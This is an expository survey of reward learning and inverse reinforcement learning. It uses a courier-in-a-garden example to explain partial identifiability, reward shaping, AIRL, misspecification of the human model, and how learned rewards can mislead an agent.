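In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) show how to calculate how well a norm serves a value. They start from an MDP without a reward. A norm changes the MDP's transitions, as a 20% income tax changes how much money you receive on payday. The norm's degree of alignment is the average change in preference from one state to the next, over all the paths it allows. In their driving example, "always drive slowly" keeps the car in a safe state, so it scores 0 for safety. "Drive fast when safe" can lead to an accident, so it scores about −0.22.

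The measure needs a number between −1 and 1 for how much someone prefers one state to another, so it still relies on preferences to evaluate norms. It also treats all paths as equally likely and counts only changes, so a car that started in an unsafe state and stayed there would also score 0.

Defenders of rewards can reply that a reward function is a modelling device and doesn't have to be a theory of value. Abel and colleagues, for example, treat reward as a way to convey a task to an agent, however the designer thinks of the task. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reply to the evidence that people choose irrationally. They argue that how people pursue a goal is a separate question from whether a reward can express it. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A list of comparisons between whole futures would be enormous and would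 give little guidance in a new situation. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

This is a good defence of using a reward to train the courier for one householder whose preferences are stable. It is weaker for the formal problem, because R* is also the standard of success there. With three householders, taking the path has a regret of 0 for the first and 1 for each of the others, while crossing the lawn has a regret of 3 for the first and 0 for the others. Neither policy is aligned with all three at a tolerance below 1, and choosing between them requires deciding how much each householder's regret should count.

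## How much human data can reveal about the reward

Suppose the garden again has one householder, with fixed preferences and a latent reward of −1 per minute and a further −5 per lawn crossing. Even if the learner models the householder correctly and can watch indefinitely, it may be unable to work out a and b, because different reward functions can fit the data equally well however much data there is. Statisticians call this *ambiguity* of the data partial identifiability.

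Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for some purposes. If a courier only ever chooses between the three-minute path and the lawn, it just needs to know whether b is greater than 2a.

### Sorting reward functions into groups

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns everything a learner would eventually observe if that were the latent reward. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f returns the same thing for both, since no amount of this data can separate them. A use for the reward is a function too. For example, g might take a reward function and return its optimal policies, and two reward functions with the same result are then interchangeable. The data suffice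 for the use when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, every group left by the data has to fit inside a single group of the use.

Suppose the courier's teacher always takes the better route. From the data in the original garden, the learner can infer that b is greater than 2a. This is enough to choose a route there, because the choice depends on the same comparison. If the path took ten minutes, the better route would depend on whether b is greater than 9a. The same data would no longer be enough, because they are consistent with both b/a = 3 and b/a = 20, and the better route differs between the two.

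A learner can't remove the ambiguity by processing the data more cleverly, because anything it computes from the data leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the data does. The same reasoning applies to the teacher's behaviour. Optimal and noisily rational teachers both choose actions by comparing *Q-values*, where the Q-value of an action is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Their behaviour therefore can't distinguish two rewards that have the same Q-values.

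### Two changes that behaviour doesn't reveal

One undetectable change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the garden, let Φ be −2.4 at the gate, −1.6 and −0.8 at the two points along the path, and 0 at the door, with γ = 1. Each step along the path raises the potential by 0.8, so its reward rises from −1 to −0.2. Crossing the lawn raises the potential by 2.4 in a single step, so its reward rises from −6 to −3.6. The return is now −0.6 for the path and −3.6 for the lawn.

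The gap between the routes is still 3, and a noisy teacher's choice depends only on that gap, so the learner can't tell a = 1 and b = 5 from a = 0.2 and b = 3.4.

Skalse and colleagues define a second change, *S′-redistribution*, for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Suppose crossing leaves a rut in the lawn half the time. The teacher's reward is −11 for a crossing that leaves a rut and −1 for one that doesn't, which averages −6 as before. A reward of +9 for a rut and −21 for no rut also averages −6. The teacher has to choose before knowing the outcome, so both rewards lead to the same choices, even though the second is higher for a rut. Redistribution also allows any reward for an outcome that can't occur.

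### What each kind of data leaves open

The table lists the changes to the reward that can't be detected from each data source, according to Skalse and colleagues. The last column applies their results to the original garden, assuming the learner knows that the reward is −a per minute and −b per crossing, and that the noisy teacher's β is 1.

| Data | Changes the data can't detect | What the courier's learner finds out |
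|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state | b > 2a |
| A noisily rational policy | Shaping and redistribution | b − 2a = 3 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to the rewards of impossible steps | a = 1, b = 5 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can never reach | b − 2a = 3 |
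| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rescaling and changes to impossible steps; in some MDPs, any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero | a > 0, b > 2a |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least rescaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps | b > 2a |

The row for a noisily rational policy covers both main models, the one Ramachandran and Amir use and the later, causal version of maximum entropy IRL. The two models predict different behaviour but leave the same ambiguity about the reward.

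A learner that sees trajectories instead of the full policy learns less about the reward, because an optimal teacher may never visit some states. The rewards in those states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the teacher's route. For example, if the teacher never goes behind a shed, the learner can infer only that nothing there is worth the detour.

Comparisons of fragments reveal the most about the reward because a fragment can be a single step or no step at all. When β = 1, the teacher prefers a minute on the path over an empty fragment with probability 0.27, so the minute's reward is −1. The teacher prefers a crossing over an empty fragment with probability 0.0025, so the crossing's reward is −6.

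Real comparisons are usually more restricted. If all the clips have the same number of steps, comparing them can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step, since it changes both sides equally. Such a constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but the courier's trips end, and subtracting 2 per step changes the path's return to −9 and the lawn's to −8, which reverses the choice. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

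### Why noise helps

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of errors shows how strong a preference is. A teacher who never errs takes the three-minute path every time, whether b is 3 or 300, so the choices show only which route the teacher prefers. A noisy teacher sometimes crosses the lawn, but does so less often the worse crossing is.

In the noisy-choice model, if P is the probability of taking the path, then

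return of the path − return of the lawn = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

With β = 1, the teacher takes the three-minute path 95.3% of the time, which gives a difference of 3. If the path takes ten minutes, the teacher takes it only 1.8% of the time, which gives −4. In terms of a and b, the two differences are

b − 2a = 3 and b − 9a = −4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 7a = 7, so a = 1 and b = 5.

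The learner has to know β for this. If β were 2, the same frequencies would give a = 0.5 and b = 2.5. The ratio b/a would still be 5, which is enough to choose between the lawn and a path of any length.

The method also needs a teacher who makes mistakes often enough. A hundred trips in each garden would include only about five crossings in the first and two walks along the path in the second, giving standard errors of roughly 0.13 for the estimate of a and 0.6 for that of b. A teacher with β = 10 would cross instead of taking the three-minute path about once in ten trillion trips, so in practice the learner would see no mistakes. Skalse and colleagues stress that the benefit depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. Many other kinds of error carry no information about how much better one option is than another.

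### One environment

Most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy if the agent will work in the environment where the data came from. Skalse and colleagues prove this for demonstrations by an optimal or noisily rational teacher, noisy comparisons of trajectories or trajectory fragments, and trajectories labelled with their exact returns. These data still leave the reward ambiguous, but every reward consistent with them leads to behaviour that is optimal under the latent reward.

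For optimal teachers, the proof assumes that the teacher sometimes takes each optimal action. The learner can then treat any action it never sees as worse, which rules out the all-zero reward. The assumption is strong, but it does little harm here if it is false. If two paths are equally good and the teacher only ever uses one, the learner will wrongly treat the other as worse, but it loses no reward by avoiding it.

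Noiseless comparisons are the exception. They give only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough when the agent has to weigh risks. Suppose the garden also has stepping stones, which take one minute but carry a 10% chance of slipping onto the grass and damaging it as much as walking across it would. The stones return 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5 on average, so they are better than the path. If b were 59 instead of 5, they would return −6.9 and the path would be better. Noiseless comparisons between outcomes can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the teacher ranks a clean crossing by the stones first, the path second and a slip last.

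Asking about gambles solves this problem. A teacher who prefers the stones, with their 10% risk, to the path, whose outcome is certain, reveals that b is less than 20. If the learner knew every preference between gambles over whole trajectories, the reward would remain ambiguous only up to rescaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of steps the agent can't reach. That ambiguity would be harmless in this environment.

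Noisily rational demonstrations have a further advantage over optimal ones if the agent optimising the learned reward may not find an optimal policy. Shaping changes the average return of every policy by the same amount, and redistribution doesn't change it at all. Every policy therefore has the same regret under the learned reward as under the latent one, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the learned reward is also nearly optimal under the latent one. Optimal demonstrations don't guarantee this, because they also fit the barely aligned reward with b = 2.01.

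### A different environment

The case for learning a reward depends largely on what happens when the environment changes. After the roadworks lengthen the path to ten minutes, a copied policy keeps the courier on the path, with a regret of 4. A learned reward with b/a = 20 does the same, but one with b/a = 3 sends the courier across the lawn, as the teacher would want. Both rewards fit everything an optimal teacher did in the original garden.

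Unlimited data from a noisy teacher in that garden wouldn't determine the reward. The data would only fix b − 2a at 3, which a = 0.2 and b = 3.4 satisfy. With those values, the ten-minute path returns −2 and the lawn −3.6, so the courier wrongly stays on the path, as it would for any a below 3/7.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result, which holds for any latent reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any set of numbers L(s, a). Some redistribution of the latent reward is indistinguishable from it in the old environment, yet its average reward in the new one is exactly L(s, a) for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

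The lawn shows how this works. Suppose the ground dries out, so that a crossing leaves a rut 10% of the time instead of 50%. Let x be the reward for a crossing without a rut and y the reward for one with a rut. The learner's data require

0.5x + 0.5y = −6

and the average reward in the dry garden is 0.9x + 0.1y. Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so some x and y satisfy the first and make the second equal to any number at all. The teacher's own values, −1 and −11, give −2, so the dry lawn is better than the three-minute path. The reward that favours ruts, with −21 and +9, gives −18 and keeps the courier off the lawn.

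The theorem covers every data source that a learner could compute from Q-values, including any number of demonstrations by optimal or noisily rational teachers. It doesn't cover comparisons of what actually happened. A noisy teacher who compares a crossing that left a rut with one that didn't reveals the difference between x and y. Comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step that was possible in the old environment, leaving unknown only the rewards of outcomes that have never occurred.

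The result also assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute among next states, but shaping is usually still possible and can cause the same damage.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, but their guarantee covers only shaping that can depend on the next state. The reward with a = 0.2 is a shaped version of the true one, but it fails after the roadworks because it depends only on the state and action. Suppose the roadworks leave the path's three steps in place but make each attempt to advance succeed only 30% of the time, so the walk takes ten minutes on average. Shaping added 0.8 to each step for bringing the courier nearer to the door. If the reward can depend on the next state, the courier gets the extra 0.8 only when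 it advances, and a failed attempt still has a reward of −1. The path then returns −7.6 and the lawn −3.6, so the courier crosses the lawn. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the courier gets the extra 0.8 on every attempt, including failures. The path then returns −2, so the courier stays on it.

Even in the first version, the learner has to assume that a failed attempt is worth −1, because no attempt ever failed in the original garden. More generally, Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

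### Removing the ambiguity by assumption

Economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that the reward of one *anchor action* in each state is known. Kang's example is a classic study of bus maintenance, in which the anchor action is replacing the engine and the modeller specifies its cost.

The method works for teachers who follow the maximum entropy model. Let aₛ be the anchor action in state s, with its reward set to zero, and let π be the teacher's policy. The state's value V(s), which includes the bonus for random choice, satisfies

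V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, aₛ] − ln π(aₛ | s)

The learner knows everything in this equation except V, and the equation has only one solution. The Q-value of any action is then V(s) + ln π(a | s), and subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state gives the action's reward.

If we knew that a = 1 for the courier, the frequency of 95.3% in the original garden would give b = 5 without a second garden.

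Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit which choices the model can describe. This is correct for the environment the data came from, but the anchor's value matters in a new environment. A learner that wrongly fixed a at 0.2 would infer b = 3.4 and predict the teacher's choices in the original garden perfectly, but it would stay on the ten-minute path in the new environment.

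Adversarial IRL tries to find the transferable part of the reward without an anchor. Fu, Luo and Levine, who introduced the method (AIRL), built shaping into a discriminator like the one in GAIL. In the version Kang analyses, each step gets the score

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g should become the reward and h should absorb any shaping. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the teacher as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the learner's current policy. Training alternates between improving this estimate and training the policy on the reward f − ln π(a | s).

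If training succeeds completely, the learner's policy matches the teacher's and the discriminator can do no better than 50%. Then exp(f) must equal the teacher's own probability of taking the action. At that point f contains only what the teacher's action frequencies already revealed, and the question is whether it splits into g and h in just one way. Kang shows that it does, apart from a constant added to the reward, if four conditions hold:

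- **The latent reward and g depend only on the state.** If g can also depend on the action, every choice of h has a matching g that fits equally well.
- **Every action has a certain outcome.** The score depends on where the agent ended up, but the teacher's choice doesn't, so with random outcomes no score of this form may fit exactly.
- **The environment links its states.** Two states are linked if both can follow from the same state in one step. Chains of these links must connect all the states, and every state must be able to follow from some state.
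- **Training reaches the exact solution.** Otherwise, f partly reflects the unfinished contest between the policy and the discriminator.

A grid where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell satisfies the condition on links. The courier's garden doesn't, because the path allows only one move at each point and no move leads back to the gate. The last condition is a practical obstacle everywhere. Even the states-only version of adversarial IRL failed to learn a usable reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze.

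Later variants of AIRL replace the actual next state with an average over the possible ones. According to Kang, this lets the score fit in random environments but doesn't make the split unique. A unique split also requires transition probabilities varied enough that only a constant potential has the same average after every action.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time. This makes the ambiguity greater, because a different potential can apply at every step. They look for the reward that fits the teacher's policy with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain it and then starting a new one, and they prove that this finds the minimum number of changes. The method helps if the teacher's preferences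 rarely change, which the data alone can't establish.

### Several environments or several teachers

The learner can also collect data in more than one environment. A noisy teacher's choices on the three-minute and ten-minute paths gave two equations, which were enough to solve for both a and b. The gardens have to differ in a relevant way, since a second three-minute path would only have repeated the first equation. Skalse and colleagues recommend this approach and cite work from 2017 and 2021 in which combining behaviour across tasks reduced the ambiguity.

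Suppose rewards depend on the state and action, and the teacher is noisily rational with a known β. A wrong reward then fits the teacher's behaviour in both environments only if it differs from the true reward by shaping in each. Shaping depends on the transition probabilities, so a second environment with different dynamics can rule out most of the wrong rewards that fit the first. In tasks that never end, the data can't rule out a constant added to every reward, but this constant doesn't affect behaviour.

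Even a perfect teacher becomes informative if the learner can vary the environment. If the teacher takes the path when it is five minutes long and the lawn when the path is seven minutes long, the learner can infer that b is between 4a and 6a. That range is narrow enough to choose the better route for any path of a whole number of minutes except six, where the two routes tie.

Instead of a second garden, the learner can use a second teacher with the same reward but a different discount factor. If this teacher has γ = 0.5, later minutes count for less and the return of the path is −1.75a. The gap between the routes is then b − 0.75a, or 4.25, and the teacher takes the path 98.6% of the time. Combining b − 0.75a = 4.25 with b − 2a = 3 from the first teacher gives a = 1 and b = 5. This works only if the learner knows both discount factors and is right that the two teachers want the same thing.

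Combining different types of data from one environment can help too. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if each distinguishes some rewards that the other can't. Q-values and exact returns are such a pair, since redistribution doesn't change Q-values and some kinds of shaping don't change returns. However, most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so the benefit is limited.

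### Choosing a reward when nothing more is known

Sometimes the learner has only one set of demonstrations but must act in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods by how they choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Some pick any such reward, which may be wrong. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and a third group minimises the average regret.

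The last two approaches need a limit on how large the rewards can be, and the demonstrations contain no information about which limit is right. Suppose the courier's learner fixes a at 1 and knows from an optimal teacher that b is at least 2. If it also assumes that b is at most 20, crossing the lawn in the ten-minute garden could have a regret of up to 11, and taking the path only up to 7, so the cautious choice is the path. With b spread evenly between 2 and 20, the mean is 11, so the path is better on average too. If the learner instead assumes that b is at most 12, both approaches favor crossing the lawn.

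A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this isn't neutral, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others. They instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, which gives every policy the teacher might demonstrate an equal share of the rewards. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state. As in Bayesian IRL, planning with the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, which they call the *centroid*, then minimises average regret. For an optimal teacher, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to the action the teacher takes in each visited state and 0 to the others. For a maximum entropy teacher who visits every state, it gives each action a reward of ln π(a | s).

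For the courier, the second formula gives a reward of about −0.05 for each attempt to set out along the path and −3.05 for crossing the lawn. Once on the path, the courier has only one action, with a reward of 0. If roadworks make each attempt succeed 30% of the time, taking the path has a return of about −0.16. The courier therefore still takes the path, with the same regret of 4 as the copied policy.

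The same thing happened in Lazzati and Metelli's simulations. They took demonstrations from one ten-by-ten grid and planned in another where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policies closely resembled ones designed to repeat the expert's actions in the same states. Planning with the centroid is optimal in the original environment if the model of the teacher is correct, so the method is a sound way to imitate. But a learner that treats all policies evenly has no reason to depart from the one it saw, so it loses the advantage of learning a reward. To do better than imitation in a new environment, the learner needs information about the reward beyond these demonstrations.

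### How quickly the estimates improve

All the results on ambiguity assume unlimited data. Recent work studies how many demonstrations a learner needs to recover what unlimited data would reveal. In Lazzati and Metelli's analysis, a learner with an optimal teacher must see every state the teacher visits at least once. If the teacher visits 100 states, each in at least 10% of runs, their bound guarantees the exact centroid from 76 demonstrations with 95% probability. A maximum entropy teacher is much harder to learn from, because the learner has to estimate the logarithms of small probabilities. With 100 states, five actions, a minimum action probability of 1% and an allowed error of 0.1, the bound is about 180 million demonstrations. This bound covers the worst case, so a typical task may need far fewer.

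Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, start from the full set of rewards that fit a maximum entropy teacher:

R(s, a) = f(s) + λ ln π(a | s) − γ E[f(s′) | s, a]

Here λ measures how randomly the teacher acts, and f can be almost any function of the state. They select one reward from this set by least squares and prove how accurately a learner can estimate it from a single long record of behaviour. This gives the estimate a definite target, but nothing in the data shows that the selected reward is the teacher's. They acknowledge that it is only a representative of the set.

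*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a reward in a new environment after a modeller has fixed it with an anchor. The paper's method solves the equations for both environments together, because if the modeller estimated the reward first and then planned with it, any error from the first stage would become part of the reward in the second. To a first approximation, the joint solution cancels the effect of the error left over when the learner fits the original environment's equations, but it doesn't remove errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

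In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, the method used "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 demonstrations and the least random target policy tested, joint estimation cut the mean squared error in the new environment's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting decisions were hardly any better, with regret falling only from 0.171 to 0.168.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features and use a maximum entropy model of the teacher. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. Earlier guarantees for how well IRL imitates the teacher improved only with the square root of n, so the same increase in data would cut the imitation error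 to about a third. No method can do much better than the new rate when outcomes are certain and the model of the teacher is correct.

Their measure of error counts an error in the weights more heavily the more strongly it affects the teacher's predicted behaviour. In the original garden, raising a by 1 and b by 2 leaves the gap between the routes unchanged, so an error in that direction adds nothing to the measured error. More walks in that garden improve the estimate of b − 2a at the fast rate but reveal nothing further about a itself.

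## What happens when the teacher is modelled wrongly

Suppose the householder doesn't much mind the lawn being crossed, with a = 1 and b = 1. Crossing returns −2 and the path returns −3, but the householder takes the path every day, wrongly believing that the gate to the lawn is locked. A learner that assumes the householder knows the garden infers that b is at least 2a. It keeps the courier on the path, with a regret of 1 per trip.

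In this case the learner has ruled out the true reward, whereas ambiguity would have left it among the candidates that fit the data. More walks along the path only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward. Researchers call such a mismatch between how the learner assumes the data arose and how they actually arose *misspecification*.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the person's false beliefs, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner sees only π, and many pairs produce a daily walk along the path:

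| Planner | Reward | Best route under that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | −1 per minute, −5 per crossing | Path |
| Picks the best route, but believes the gate is locked | −1 per minute, −1 per crossing | Lawn |
| Picks the worst route | +1 per minute, +5 per crossing | Lawn |
| Takes the path whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Either |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 for whatever the teacher does, 0 otherwise | Path |

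Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward. Observing the teacher in more gardens doesn't identify the reward function, because someone who always picks the worst option under −R behaves in every garden exactly like someone who always picks the best option under R.

Without any assumption about the planner, an agent can't limit its losses much. Suppose a courier can take the path or cross the lawn, and either route could be better by up to D. If it takes the path with probability p, its expected loss could be as high as (1 − p)D if the path is better and pD if the lawn is better. The larger of these is at least D/2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

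When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that this preference doesn't pick out the right pair. A program that produces p and R needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But a program for π needs only a few extra lines to produce the last two pairs in the table, which are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the sensible pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

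Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about the negated reward holds without this conjecture, but it depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could express the sensible pair as a very short program. A preference for simplicity still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

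### Assumptions that rule out the wrong splits

People constantly infer what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and they call these *normative assumptions*. For instance, assuming that people usually succeed at easy tasks would rule out a planner that picks the worst route.

Such assumptions could also concern how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged the odds from her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. Someone who could see whether Alice reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she wanted, but they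 would have to interpret the parts of her reasoning correctly.

Another reply is to learn the planner from tasks whose reward is known. Suppose the lawn is about to be dug up, so everyone agrees that only time matters today. A householder who still takes the three-minute path must be planning badly or believe that the lawn is closed. Offering a choice between a two-minute path and a four-minute path distinguishes these explanations, because a planner that picks the worst route would take the four-minute path. The learner can then interpret the original walks correctly.

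Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early method that combines supervised learning on tasks with known rewards with the assumption that the planner is close to noisily rational. Others have modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. These approaches are reasonable, but they rest on normative assumptions. Learning from known tasks works only if the teacher accepts the stated reward and plans the same way when the reward is unknown to the learner.

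### How much error a learner can tolerate

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy if its model of the teacher were correct. They ask when this reward has the same optimal policies as the teacher's true reward, or ranks all policies in the same order.

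| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal teacher | None | The ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Noisy choice | Any, if the teacher sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

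The noisy-choice model is much safer than assuming a perfect teacher. It finds the right route for a householder who crosses the lawn on one trip in ten, whatever causes the lapses. It fails in the locked-gate example because the better route isn't the one the householder takes most often.

None of the three models allows for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The locked gate is an example of wrong transition probabilities, because the learner plans as if the gate opens and the householder plans as if it doesn't.

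These results treat a reward as either right or wrong. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to measure how wrong the reward can be. They prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large.

In the courier's garden, for example, the teacher has b = 5 and doesn't discount, but the learner assumes γ = 0.99. If the learner fixes a at 1, it infers b = 4.97, which is almost right. But if it can give any reward to any step, it could add 990 to the first step of the path, and subtract 10 from the second and 1,000 from the third. At γ = 0.99 these changes cancel (990 − 9.9 − 980.1 = 0), so the altered reward fits the teacher's choices equally well. Without discounting they add up to −20, so a courier that plans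 without discounting, as the teacher does, crosses the lawn. If the learner assumed γ = 0.9999, larger changes would have the same effect.

The theorem covers the worst reward that fits the data, and most learners wouldn't choose one with steps worth 990 and −1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid the problem, as long as the true reward stays among them. An error about transitions can be equally damaging in theory, but in the locked gate example it causes trouble even without an extreme reward.

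Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can produce rewards almost as far apart as possible. This applies to any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including noisy choice. For example, a teacher with a = 1 and β = 1 takes the path on 50.25% of trips if b = 2.01 and on 49.75% if b = 1.99. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum, even though taking the wrong route loses only 0.01. The distance is this large because STARC ignores the scale of a reward.

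### Judging a fragment by what comes next

When people compare short fragments of behaviour, the learner has to assume what makes one fragment better than another. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) discusses three scores that people might use. The table applies them to a householder with a = 1 and b = 5, who compares a minute spent waiting at the gate with the first two minutes of the path.

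| Score | Waiting at the gate | Two minutes on the path | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward within the fragment | −1 | −2 | Waiting |
| Regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best | 1 | 0 | Path |
| *Bootstrapped return*, the summed reward plus the return expected afterwards | −1 − 3 = −4 | −2 − 1 = −3 | Path |

Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people compare behaviours by their summed reward, which implies that the householder would prefer the courier to stand still. In 2024, Knox and colleagues proposed that regret describes people's preferences better. Marklund and Van Roy object that a learner can recover the reward from regret only if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct.

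In one example, a robot in a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. In one fragment it moves one step left, away from the treasure, and in the other it moves two steps right, towards it. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps round prefers the step to the left. A learner that knows the real grid and assumes the person judges by regret concludes that the left edge contains something valuable. A learner that assumes the person judges by bootstrapped return instead fits two functions, a reward r and the person's estimate V of what each state leads to. It can then attribute the preference to a high V at the left edge without changing r.

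Their *alignment theorem* gives conditions under which this works. It assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete, infinitely long futures. It also assumes that the person compares fragments by imagining how each would continue, always using the same picture of the future. This picture can be completely wrong, but the effect of the starting point must eventually fade in it. Some pair (r, V) then reproduces all the person's comparisons between fragments, and in any such pair, r represents the person's preferences over complete futures.

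When two fragments end in the same state, V is the same for both and only their rewards differ. A householder who thinks the lawn gate is locked would still prefer a recording of a completed lawn crossing to one of the path, because both end at the door and the crossing's total reward is −2, against −3 for the path.

The bootstrapped model is also the safer choice when the learner doesn't know how people judge fragments. If people use summed reward, the model still recovers the right reward, with V equal to zero. It also works for people who judge by regret, if they and the agent have the same correct beliefs. A learner that assumes summed reward or regret generally fails when people use bootstrapped return. In simulations, Marklund and Van Roy's algorithm recovered the reward from choices based on false beliefs. The bootstrapped model itself generated those choices, so the simulations don't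 test whether people choose this way.

### A means learned as an end

If people look ahead but the learner assumes they don't, the learner assigns reward to states for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state example to show how badly this can turn out.

The courier waits at the gate, where the reward is 0, and each minute a parcel arrives with probability ε = 0.01. When one arrives, the courier moves onto the path, where the reward is −1 per minute. From the path it can either stay or go to the door, where delivering the parcel has a reward of M = 100. It then returns to the gate. A round takes 102 minutes on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per minute. The worst policy is to stay on the path forever, which earns −1 per minute.

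The path has a low reward but a high value, because it leads directly to the door. Setting the gate's value V* to 0, the path's is 97.1 and the door's is 99.0. Suppose the learned reward is mostly right but includes a small share κ of this value:

r̂ = (1 − κ) r + κ V*

With κ = 0.03, the path's learned reward is about 1.9 and the door's about 100. Staying on the path earns 1.9 per minute, while making deliveries earns (1.9 + 100)/102, or about 1.0, so the courier stays on the path with its parcel. In this example, a share just over 2% is enough to cause the failure. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst possible policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

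They also show how a standard method could learn such a reward. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes summed reward. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, so κ is 1. Staying on the path then beats making deliveries if

(1/ε + 1) · V*(path) > V*(door)

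This simplifies to M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, M need only exceed about 1.01, so the courier fails at almost any delivery worth making. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't correct the error, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

The mistaken reward gives the agent a bonus for every minute it stays in a state, whereas potential shaping takes its bonus back when the agent leaves. Longer fragments reduce the confusion but don't remove it. The theorem covers only this small environment, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact formula for the mixture is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect similar failures where the goal is rarely reachable and an agent can linger in an undesirable state just before it.

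### Teachers who see only part of what happened

Suppose b = 5 again, and the householder sees the courier leave and arrive but can't see the lawn. A one-minute trip looks like a fast walk along the path, so the householder rates it −1, compared with −3 for a normal walk. A learner that takes these ratings at face value sends the courier across the lawn and incurs a regret of 3.

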